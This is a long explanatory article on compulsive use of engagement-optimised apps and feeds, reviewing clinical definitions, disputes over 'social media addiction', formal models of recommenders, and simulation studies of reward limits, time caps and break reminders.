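# Behavioural addiction in engagement-optimised systems: limiting rewards and consumption to protect vulnerable users

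## What compulsive use is, and two ways to limit it

A person with a behavioural addiction has impaired control over an activity that doesn't involve a drug, and persists in it despite harm. Gambling is the established example. Researchers have since applied the idea to video games, social media and other digital products, though clinicians disagree about how broadly it applies. Many of these products are engagement-optimised systems, meaning that their makers tune the ranking, notifications or rewards to increase use. Some people use them more than they want to. One remedy is to make the product less rewarding, and another is to cap how much a person may use it.

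An ordinary evening on a short-video app illustrates most of the relevant features. At nine o'clock a woman's locked phone shows an alert about a friend's new post (a push notification). She opens the app, meaning to stay for ten minutes. The first video starts without a tap (autoplay), and each time she swipes, another loads, without end (infinite scroll). Most clips bore her, but now and then one makes her laugh, and she can't predict which it will be. At half past ten she puts the phone down, annoyed with herself. The app records her engagement, meaning how long she stays on each clip, what she likes, when she leaves and whether she comes back the next day.

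The recommender is the algorithm that chooses which clip she sees next. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe the usual steps. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks a pool of plausible candidates out of what can be billions of items, gives each candidate a score, and then adjusts the order a little, for instance to avoid repetition. In the traditional design the score is a weighted sum of predictions:

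score = w₁ × P(watch) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on this item, and the company chooses the weights w. If the woman lingers over a cooking video, P(watch) goes up for similar videos, and she gets more of them. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok judges its recommender by two key metrics, retention and time spent.

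The occasional very funny clip influences a user more than its share of her viewing time would suggest. In *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) describe dopamine as a learning signal that tracks the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward she received. If she expects a clip worth 3 out of 10 and gets an 8, the surprise of +5 reinforces the swipe that preceded it. A clip that she fully expected to be an 8 would teach her nothing new. Eken and colleagues use this to explain why gambling and online gaming can become so persistent, and they list variable rewards among the mechanisms of digital platforms in general. Extending the explanation from slot machines to video feeds is partly an analogy, but regulators have begun to take it seriously. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s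 addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that "rewarding" users with new content can increase the urge to keep scrolling.

The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, names habit formation and self-control problems as two hallmark features of addiction. Habit formation means that use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. A self-control problem means consuming more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, as the woman did when she chose ten minutes at nine o'clock and then took ninety. Each can occur without the other. Someone who practises the piano every day has formed a habit without regretting it, and someone else can stay far too late at one party without wanting to go to another. On a feed, the two reinforce each other, because an evening of overuse makes the next evening harder to keep short.

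Compulsive use is use that continues even though the user, on reflection, would rather stop. The woman's evening fits this definition, although no psychiatrist would diagnose her based on that evening alone.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Psychiatrists rely on two catalogues of disorders, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 (now revised as DSM-5-TR) and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both include gambling disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *Technology Addictions* explains that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the DSM, which lists internet gaming in an appendix as a condition that needs further study.

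ICD-11 goes further and includes gaming disorder. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating play despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's family life, education, work or another important area, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. WHO adds that only a small proportion of players have the disorder.

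Neither diagnostic manual lists social media addiction, and researchers tend to write "problematic social media use" instead. Velez, Rached and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Use in Youth*, define this as excessive or compulsive use with impaired control, preoccupation, withdrawal and serious interference with daily life. They say researchers chose the phrase to avoid treating routine behaviour as illness. Clinicians may still be able to diagnose severe cases. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, points to a residual category in ICD-11, "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviours", that might cover social media.

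Hours of use alone don't show whether use is compulsive. The American Psychiatric Association gives the example of a child who plays games for two or three hours a night but gets good grades, plays sports and sees friends. That child may be fine. If another child plays for similar hours but is dropping activities, doing worse at school and growing moodier at home, a parent might want professional help.

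### The dispute over the word

The best clinical evidence for calling some social media use an addiction compares it with gaming disorder, which the WHO already recognises. In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 81 patients aged 12 to 19 who had come to two Chinese hospitals because of excessive internet use and spent at least 40 hours a week on social media. Psychiatrists interviewed them using the ICD-11 gaming criteria, with social media in place of games. The comparison groups were 81 patients with gaming disorder and 243 adolescents with neither problem.

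The two patient groups had nearly the same average scores, 25.2 and 25.3 on an impulsivity scale and 8.8 and 8.7 on a depression questionnaire. Both groups scored well above ordinary users of social media and games. Psychiatrists rated 53 of the social media patients and 52 of the gaming patients as markedly or severely ill. If the gaming patients have an addiction, it is hard to argue from these numbers that the social media patients don't.

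But some of the likeness comes from the study's design. Every patient had to meet the same four criteria and pass the same 40-hour mark to enter, and the team excluded anyone with another current psychiatric diagnosis. So Xie and colleagues give good grounds for thinking that some young people fit the pattern of an addiction, but not for estimating how many.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that very few ordinary users were at risk of addiction. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release on their paper in *Scientific Reports*, they surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram. 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. On this view, most people who use social media heavily do so out of habit, without the craving and withdrawal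 that mark an addiction.

Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage explains part of the gap. They counted 4,383 articles with the phrase "social media addiction" in three years of American news, and 50 with "social media habit". The label itself may do some harm, because in their experiment with another 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

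The 2% amounts to only about eight people, and the survey's respondents averaged 44 years of age. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls the respondents' age the study's most important limitation and says she would like to see it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. In the same collection of reactions, Esther Rincón, who also researches psychology and technology, agrees that habit and addiction are different but reports very serious cases among children and adolescents in clinical practice. The survey is decent evidence that most adult Instagram users are not addicted, but it provides little evidence about 14-year-olds on TikTok.

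Larger estimates usually come from questionnaires, and they depend heavily on the choice of items and cut-off. The most popular questionnaire, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six items, one for each supposed component of addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave it to 2,761 Spanish adolescents. Four components (using social media to escape bad moods, failing to cut down, feeling bad without it, and conflict with other parts of life) were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. The other two, thinking about social media a lot and wanting to use it more, were associated with less of all three and with higher life satisfaction, so they look like signs of enthusiasm.

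Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025), in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, used the same scale in a German survey of 3,252 people aged 16 and over. Each of the six items is scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 6 to 30. They classed 17.6% of social network users as at risk of addiction, using a cut-off of 19. With a cut-off of 24, which other researchers had proposed for an actual disorder, the share was 4.7%. Someone who scores 5 on both enthusiasm items can reach 19 by averaging little over 2 on the four items that track distress, whereas reaching 24 would require an average of 3.5. The 17.6% therefore probably includes keen users as well as troubled ones.

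Several specialists take a middle position. Kuntz (2026), in *Engineered Addiction*, quotes Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, who thinks that some people may have a social media addiction in the classic sense, like addiction to alcohol or opioids, but that the group may be small. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi takes a similar position in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece prompted by cases such as K.G.M.'s, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. Nesi accepts the word "addiction" for the few who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority. She also argues that applying it to average use weakens the case for holding platforms to account, because it shifts attention from design to individual diagnosis.

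### Why a limit does not need a diagnosis

Even if all that is correct, and true addicts are a few per cent of users, the woman with the phone still lost eighty minutes that she had meant to spend otherwise. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would prefer, and that social media and smartphones rank among the top activities for which people perceive self-control problems.

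Economists usually model such a problem as present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Say that another half hour of video gives 8 units of pleasure tonight and causes 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. At breakfast, the woman counts both in full, gets 8 − 10 = −2, and resolves to stop at ten o'clock. At ten o'clock, she counts tomorrow's tiredness at only 70% of its true size, gets 8 − 7 = +1, and carries on. This can happen without craving, withdrawal or twelve months of impairment. A limit that ends the session at ten o'clock leaves her better off by the standard she set for herself.

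A reader may fairly ask why the woman's preference at breakfast should count for more than her preference at ten, when she is having fun. Complaints about overuse are also weak evidence, because complaining takes little effort, and Anderson and Wood's experiment suggests that talk of addiction can itself make people feel less in control. People accepting a real restriction when offered one would be stronger evidence, which is one reason Allcott and colleagues ran a trial of self-set time limits. The argument is stronger for offering limits than for imposing them. To impose one, a government needs a further reason, such as the user's age or harm that users fail to foresee.

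Anderson and Wood thus object mainly to the diagnosis. If most overuse is habit, therapy for addiction is the wrong treatment for most people, and small changes to cues and convenience look more promising. Martín-María mentions turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight and setting the screen to greyscale.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of compulsive use or harm because of age, impulsivity, mental health or circumstances. Researchers name adolescents most often. Impulsivity seems to precede heavy use, not only follow it. In *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use*, Grund and Luciana (2025) used data on 4,754 American children and found that urgency, a facet of impulsivity, at ages 9 to 10 predicted more screen time at ages 12 to 15. The children hardly used screens at the earlier ages. Velez and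 colleagues add loneliness, discrimination and family dynamics as risk factors. For AI companions, they single out young people with social anxiety, neurodevelopmental conditions or few friends.

Adults belong in the definition too. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) refers to "minors and vulnerable adults", and the German survey supports including adults. Its at-risk social network users had an average age of 36, compared with 52 for the others. A rule covering only minors would miss most of them. Vulnerability can also come and go, as Eken and colleagues stress, so the same person may be at risk during a lonely winter but not the following summer.

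### Reward limitation and consumption caps

Reward limitation makes continued use less rewarding without restricting how long the user can continue. A company can switch off autoplay, drop the prize for logging in every day, lower the maximum stake on a slot game or make the feed less compelling. Harpenau and colleagues review some experiments with such changes. Turning off autoplay on Netflix shortened sessions and cut viewing time. TikTok users who switched to a less personalised feed used the app less and regulated themselves better, but they also enjoyed it less. Turning off notifications did not change how people used their phones. The method can therefore work, depending on the feature, but it may make all use less enjoyable, including the use that the user wanted.

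A consumption cap limits how much people can use a product, in time, sessions or money, without changing the product itself. It affects only people who would have continued past the cap, and it blocks all their further use, whether or not they would have regretted it.

A soft cap is a prompt or default that the user can dismiss, such as a message after an hour that goes away with a tap. A hard cap stops use. Soft caps are weaker because they leave the decision to the person they are meant to restrain, while that person is still using the system.

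She might also set the limit herself, at breakfast. It is then a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own future choices. Self-set limits leave the judgement to the user but reach only those who see a problem and sign up. To reach the others, a company, a parent or a government can impose a limit on all users or on a target group. Lawmakers often target by age because a platform can check a birth date, with some difficulty, but has no comparable test for impulsivity or loneliness.

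Real and proposed limits mix these features:

| Case | Kind of limit | Who sets it | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated feeds that hold back | Reward limitation | Platform | All users |
| Trial by Allcott and colleagues | Cap on time | The user | Adults who took part |
| Economic models of outside limits | Mainly caps, in theory | Government or platform | Depends on the model |
| Chinese rules for games | Reward limitation and a hard cap on time | Government | Minors |
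| Online gambling rules | Lower stakes (reward limitation) and caps on losses | Mostly regulators, sometimes the gambler | All gamblers, with some stricter rules for young adults |
| European Union action on reward schemes and endless feeds | Mainly reward limitation | Regulator | All users |
| Virginia's social media law | Cap of one hour a day, which a parent can change | State government | Under-16s |
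| AI companion chatbots | Soft caps (reminders) and hard caps on time | Governments and companies | Mostly minors |

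## Why engagement is a poor measure of what users want

A company that ranks clips by how likely people are to watch and like them assumes that people's choices reveal what they value, an idea economists call revealed preference. If that holds, a longer session means a happier user, and maximising engagement is a sensible way to serve people. The assumption is also convenient, because every session produces behavioural data and surveys yield far less.

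*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of crisps. If a party guest eats nearly all of them, the host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will put it somewhere else. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine, but the host can't distinguish the two cases just by how much the guest has eaten.

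Clicks are ambiguous evidence of what users want. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, gives the example of hate-watching. Someone who watches a video because it annoys her, and wants no more like it, can leave the same behavioural record as a fan.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the top ten from Twitter's engagement-based ranking, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users said of each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it. The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, yet randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked timeline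 made people spend more time on the site. This is some evidence that time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want. The study doesn't show that anyone stayed longer than they meant to, which is the question for compulsive use.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. They leave aside platforms that choose addictiveness for profit. Each user in the model has an impulsive self (the paper's "system 1"), which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self ("system 2"), which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

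As a simplified example, suppose that the woman with the short-video app has already seen everything she came for, and another clip starts. After each clip, her impulsive self carries on with probability p, so she watches an expected 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) clips. That is 2 clips at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. If her reflective self loses one unit of sleep with each clip, this increase in p raises both the engagement the platform records and her expected loss fivefold.

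The full model adds the part of the session that she does want. It has four parameters:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self |
| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| v | Value | The average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more |
| W | Outside option | What she would gain by spending that time elsewhere |

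Whenever a clip appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise, the reflective self takes over and stays only if it still wants more. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an overrun. The expected overrun is p/(1 − p) items, one fewer than in the simplified example, because the last clip she wanted may not hook her, and then she leaves at once. During the overrun she gains nothing and loses W per item:

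session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With W set at 1 and some invented values for the rest, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | p | q | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 3 | 14 | 25 |
| Padded out | 0.5 | 0.923 | 1.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
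| Too moreish | 0.95 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these feeds produce sessions of 14 items, so a platform that looks only at session length can't tell them apart, even though one has nearly tripled the user's utility and another has reduced it almost to zero.

On the last feed, the expected overrun of 19 items would outweigh the benefit of the part she wants, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". If a platform kept increasing the moreishness of its content, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. They prove that if moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the highest engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, because the platform increases moreishness until she is about to quit.

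### When more engagement means less utility

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish (harder to stop consuming) or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Someone with perfect self-control would still watch the whole series if she needed the answer, so a gap between engagement and utility isn't by itself evidence of compulsion.

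They also prove that maximising engagement gives the user nearly the best utility available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed would hold the user for six items, their bound limits the user's loss to about 1.5 units out of roughly 12. Engagement is therefore a decent measure for a feed like this, though a bad one for a feed of very moreish content.

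Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Funny clips are hard to stop watching partly because they are good. If value in the starting feed rises from 3 towards 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's utility is 10 with no moreishness (p = 0), peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, and falls to zero when p is about 0.94. Removing everything moreish would therefore leave her slightly worse off than she could be.

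The number of choices on the screen also matters. Suppose each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of hooking the impulsive self. With five thumbnails, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of suggestions that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for users, though they also construct a case where it is lower.

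The main philosophical weakness is that the utility formula gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. If the woman's fun at ten o'clock counts for something, the calculated losses from the same behaviour are smaller.

The model also leaves out much of what clinicians mean by addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that formal models of addictive substances account for how past consumption changes later utility, and theirs does not. The user in their model does not change between sessions, so no habit forms, and neither the user nor the feed learns over time. Moreishness is best read as a model of a self-control problem within one session.

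### Temptation and enrichment

Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item people pick. In their model, each item offers a given user some enrichment, meaning what she gets out of it by her own standards, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

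choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that her choices depend mostly on temptation. Her options always include something outside the platform, such as sleep, revision or a gambling site.

The outside option matters because people can ignore worthy recommendations. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's postal DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where they had little else to do.

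Anwar and colleagues describe a user whose alternative is online gambling. The numbers here are invented, with λ = 0.25 for choices:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends the informational video, the user gambles instead and gets no enrichment, because gambling tempts him more (4.5) than the video does (3.5). Cat videos keep him from gambling and give him an enrichment of 2. The popular science show is just tempting enough to keep him from gambling too, and it gives him 5. If his alternative were revising for an exam, the right recommendation might be something dull, or nothing at all.

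The general rule is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment. This is the item's enrichment multiplied by the chance that the user picks it, plus the enrichment of whatever the user would do instead multiplied by the chance that they don't. Anwar and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better over many rounds, provided that the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time of each recommendation.

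No real platform knows that much, so it has to estimate enrichment. Choices alone won't do, since they mix enrichment with temptation. Anwar and colleagues add ratings, and assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose that the weight on enrichment is 0.75 in ratings. The cat videos then have a choice score of 6.5 and a rating score of 3.5, which gives two equations:

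0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 6.5

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 3.5

The only solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. In practice the platform sees which option the user chose but doesn't know the choice scores or the weights. The estimation procedure therefore starts from guesses for all the unknowns and adjusts them together until the predicted ratings and choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. It also needs the average enrichment of people's outside options, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with brief surveys.

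The estimate depends on people being more reflective when they rate films. If the weights were the same in both settings, the two equations would have identical left-hand sides, and more data of the same kind couldn't separate enrichment from temptation. People might also rate films as they think they should, and the estimate would then include their aspirations as well as their enjoyment.

### What the tests found

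Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, with 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. The users saw random recommendations for 25 rounds to provide training data, then 15 recommendations a round from one of five algorithms for the next 50. The new algorithm gave users more enrichment than the other four, which ranked items by clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment. This held whether it was given the users' true parameters or had to estimate them.

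Among the losing algorithms, ranking by clicks or pure temptation did better than ranking by ratings or pure enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives. The tempting items kept users away from something worse. When the platform's items were more tempting but less enriching than the alternatives, the usual recommenders did harm by keeping people from better things elsewhere. The case for making a feed less tempting therefore depends partly on what people would do with the time instead, and a platform has little data on that.

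The second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens records what people thought of films but not which films a recommender offered them or which they turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the missing data. They took 25 ratings from each sampled user, treated each rating as one choice, and generated lists of recommendations the user might have seen. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They then estimated how tempting each film was, treated the estimates as the true values, and ran 50 rounds of simulated viewing. Their algorithm again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

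This test is weaker than the phrase "real-world data" suggests. The ratings are real, but the temptation and the choices in the final comparison both come from the model. The algorithm was designed around the same assumptions about temptation and enrichment, so it ought to do well. The result shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would help anyone.

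Neither test provides much evidence about compulsion. The simulated users choose once per round for a fixed number of rounds, so they can make poor choices but can't spend too long on the product. They don't develop habits, crave anything or try to cut down and fail. Anwar and colleagues also say that their results apply better to YouTube and Netflix than to Instagram or X, where people take in each item almost instantly and consume nearly every recommendation. That leaves out many of the feeds that worry clinicians most. A direct test would give the new ranking to people who say they overuse a product, and check weeks later whether they used it less and were glad of it.

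Anwar and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by arguing that any recommender has to serve one self or the other, and that a platform could let users choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start. They expect that users would always choose the enriching kind, because the reflective self would be choosing. That is probably too confident. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, but 29% preferred the baseline feed. The method was different, so this only hints at how people would choose, but it suggests they would not all choose the enriching kind.

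### What a willing platform could do

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether people stay on its feed because they value it or because it is moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming. It could ask people after a session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. It could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions combined with fewer visits suggest that people have begun to stay away. Or it could suggest a break during the session, as a soft cap on use. People who still want more will carry on, while those who, on reflection, have had enough get a chance to leave. If many people leave right after a break, the feed was keeping them longer than they wanted to stay.

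These signals could still miss vulnerable users. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict between the two selves differs from person to person. Suppose the same feed has a p of 0.5 for nine users and 0.9 for a tenth. With the other values from the starting feed, average utility is 8.2, which looks healthy, although the tenth user gets only 1. A platform would have to look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

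Asking people what they want has limits too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited news recommendations and found that 77% of 698 users had listed the category they clicked on most among their interests. But the stated interests missed much of the variety in their reading, which may be due partly to temptation and partly to curiosity. How people are asked also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants who set their preferences through a structured manual method, without an interview, showed no clear preference for the resulting feed. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that puts prompts for reflection in the feed. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than other participants did, but neither difference was statistically significant.

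Users can also try to train the feed by refusing to engage with what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to work out how hard this is. Take a listener who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. The reflective self decides whether to start playing something, and the impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. If the singer holds the listener for 10 songs and calm music for 4, the listener has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before recommending calm music leads to more listening. With each refusal, the listener gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The algorithm steers everyone else towards its objective. Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes some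 effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, describes recommenders as centred on engagement but also using many other signals, because engagement may not match value to users. But evaluation still relies mainly on clicks and similar measures, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026).

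Better measurement could prevent some of the unwanted viewing that a cap is meant to prevent, and do so more precisely. On the feed with p = 0.9, a hard cap of ten items would cut off about 11% of sessions while the woman still wanted more, yet allow nine unwanted items in a session where she had wanted only one. If the platform found out what was hooking her and brought p back down to 0.5, the expected overrun would fall from nine items to one, and she could stay as long as she was interested. But her average session would also fall from 14 items to 6, which a company that judges its recommender by time spent would count as a failure.

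## Simulations of feeds that drive overuse and feeds that hold back

A company could also build restraint into the recommender by rewarding it for letting people leave the feed. Trying this on real users would take months, and a fair comparison would leave some of them on a feed that the researchers expected to harm them. Several groups have therefore started with simulated users. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) lists three advantages of simulations over long studies of real people: they are easier to run, they are easier to control, and they put nobody at risk. But simulated users behave only as their equations specify, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about compulsive use.

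### A user with a habit and a plan

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a user who values each possible action in two ways. The habitual value is a running score that goes up or down with each reward. It is quick to compute, but a penalty that arrives late changes it only after many repetitions. The planned value comes from a learned map of which situations follow which actions, so it takes later consequences into account sooner. The user acts on a weighted average:

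Q = β × Q(planned) + (1 − β) × Q(habitual)

Q is the estimated long-run value of an action in the current situation, and β is the weight on planning, from 0 to 1. In the two-selves model one self or the other decides, whereas here both contribute to every choice, and the user learns from the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching another clip has a habitual value of 8 and a planned value of 2, while going to bed has a habitual value of 3 and a planned value of 6. At β = 0.8, which puts 80% of the weight on planned values, the clip scores 3.2 and bed scores 5.4, so the user stops. At β = 0.2, the clip scores 6.8 and bed scores 3.6, so the user keeps watching. The two options score equally when β is about 0.56.

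This simulated user has only a few possible states: healthy and neutral states, a short session on the app, a long session, and the unpleasant aftereffects of a long session. In the example that Livella and colleagues give, a short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one. The user can also leave a long session, and some states allow brief use with little harm.

The recommender is a multi-armed bandit, a learning method named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is an item or type of content, and the main experiments use four. An engagement module receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. For each arm, it keeps an average of these scores that gives recent responses the most weight. If an arm's average is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, one acceptance raises it to 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

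Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, varying β and how fast the engagement module learned. They created three populations by setting the rewards attached to content in advance. Most content was highly addictive for the first population, most was not for the second, and the third had a mix. They then classified behaviour in segments of 200 steps. "Addicted" users chose short-term rewards too often, "healthy" users followed the best long-run strategy, "balanced" users alternated between the app and healthy activities, and the rest were "uncertain".

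In the simulation, when two modules both maximised engagement, most users with highly addictive content became addicted, and most users with non-addictive content gradually left the platform. The first result is unsurprising given how the researchers had set the rewards. The more interesting result is that so few users settled into moderate use.

### Rewarding the end of a session

Livella and colleagues then paired an engagement module with one that had the opposite goal. The second module received +1 when the user avoided content and −1 when the user prolonged use. With this pair, fewer users became addicted and more were balanced, but over time many left the platform.

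This probably happened because the second module lost no reward by driving people away, since a user who never comes back never has a long session. The engagement module should have counteracted this, but each module learned only from its own feedback, and their updates became unbalanced. Slowing the engagement module down helped because it gave the second module time to learn how to keep short visits from turning into long ones.

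Joint training addressed the imbalance by updating both modules after every user response. For example, if a clip is popular but tends to lead to long sessions, both facts can affect the next recommendation, whichever module makes it. Balanced behaviour became more stable, and addiction fell substantially across the populations. The result also held with 16 arms instead of four.

Livella and colleagues say that the paired recommender reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. Their three-page paper describes the results in words, without percentages, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

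On a real platform, somebody would also have to decide when a session counts as prolonged. In the simulation, a long session is a separate state that leads towards harm. But real users are often glad of a long session, and a module that penalises length would discourage those sessions too. The paired recommender would therefore share this weakness with a consumption cap, but to a lesser degree, because it makes the feed less inviting instead of closing it.

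### When to suggest a break

A platform can interrupt the feed instead of changing what it shows. Many apps already offer break reminders, but users have to set them up. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) propose that the platform learn how often to remind each user.

They borrow a model from ecology. When foxes are numerous they eat most of the rabbits, then go hungry and die off, and the rabbits recover. In the model, a user's rate of engagement corresponds to the foxes and the user's interest to the rabbits:

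change in λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

change in z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user asks for another item, z is interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the share of requests that the platform answers with a break. The other letters are constants: α is how fast engagement fades by itself, β is how strongly good recommendations increase it (and has nothing to do with the β of the previous model), γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast consumption depletes it. Engagement and interest rise and fall in turn, and the swings shrink until engagement settles at

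λ* = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − α/(β(1 − p)))

as long as that number is positive. If it isn't, the user leaves. The break rate with the highest long-term engagement is p* = 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

For a user with γ = δ and β = 4α, engagement settles at 0.75 without breaks. The best break rate, 50%, raises it to 1. For a user with β = 1.5α, any breaks lower engagement. In this model, breaks therefore raise engagement for the users whom the feed attracts most, and a clinician might recommend breaks for roughly the same users.

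These figures count every request, including those that the platform answers with a break. In the example, the user comes back a third more often, but the number of items she sees falls by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5 per unit of time. So the breaks would reduce consumption in this model, even though Saig and Rosenfeld choose them to maximise engagement. However, coming back more often is a dubious benefit for a user who complains that she keeps checking her phone.

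Platforms don't know a user's α or β, so the proposed method tries a few break rates on small groups of users and trains a model to predict each user's engagement at each rate. It then fits the curve for λ* to those predictions and picks the rate at the curve's peak.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested this with a million film ratings from MovieLens. The ratings determined how much each simulated user liked each film, and a step-by-step version of the same equations determined when the user came back. After trials with break rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%, the method raised long-term engagement among 1,000 test users by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A simpler rule, which suggested a break to anyone whose consumption passed a fixed threshold, raised it by 5.74%. Personalisation therefore added very little here, although the simple rule needed the right threshold. The researchers chose the best one,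 16, after seeing the results, and a threshold of 14 did worse than no breaks.

The simulated users also took every break they were given, whereas real users could ignore a soft cap like this one.

The larger problem is the goal of long-term engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that a platform has to look after its users' well-being to achieve it, which is plausible for people who get bored or burn out. But someone who scrolls until one in the morning every night for three years, and regrets it, is also engaged for the long term. The model has no term for regret, so it treats her the same as a contented regular user. In an appendix on ethics, Saig and Rosenfeld warn that a break schedule could be used to foster addictive habits by varying rewards over time in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses.

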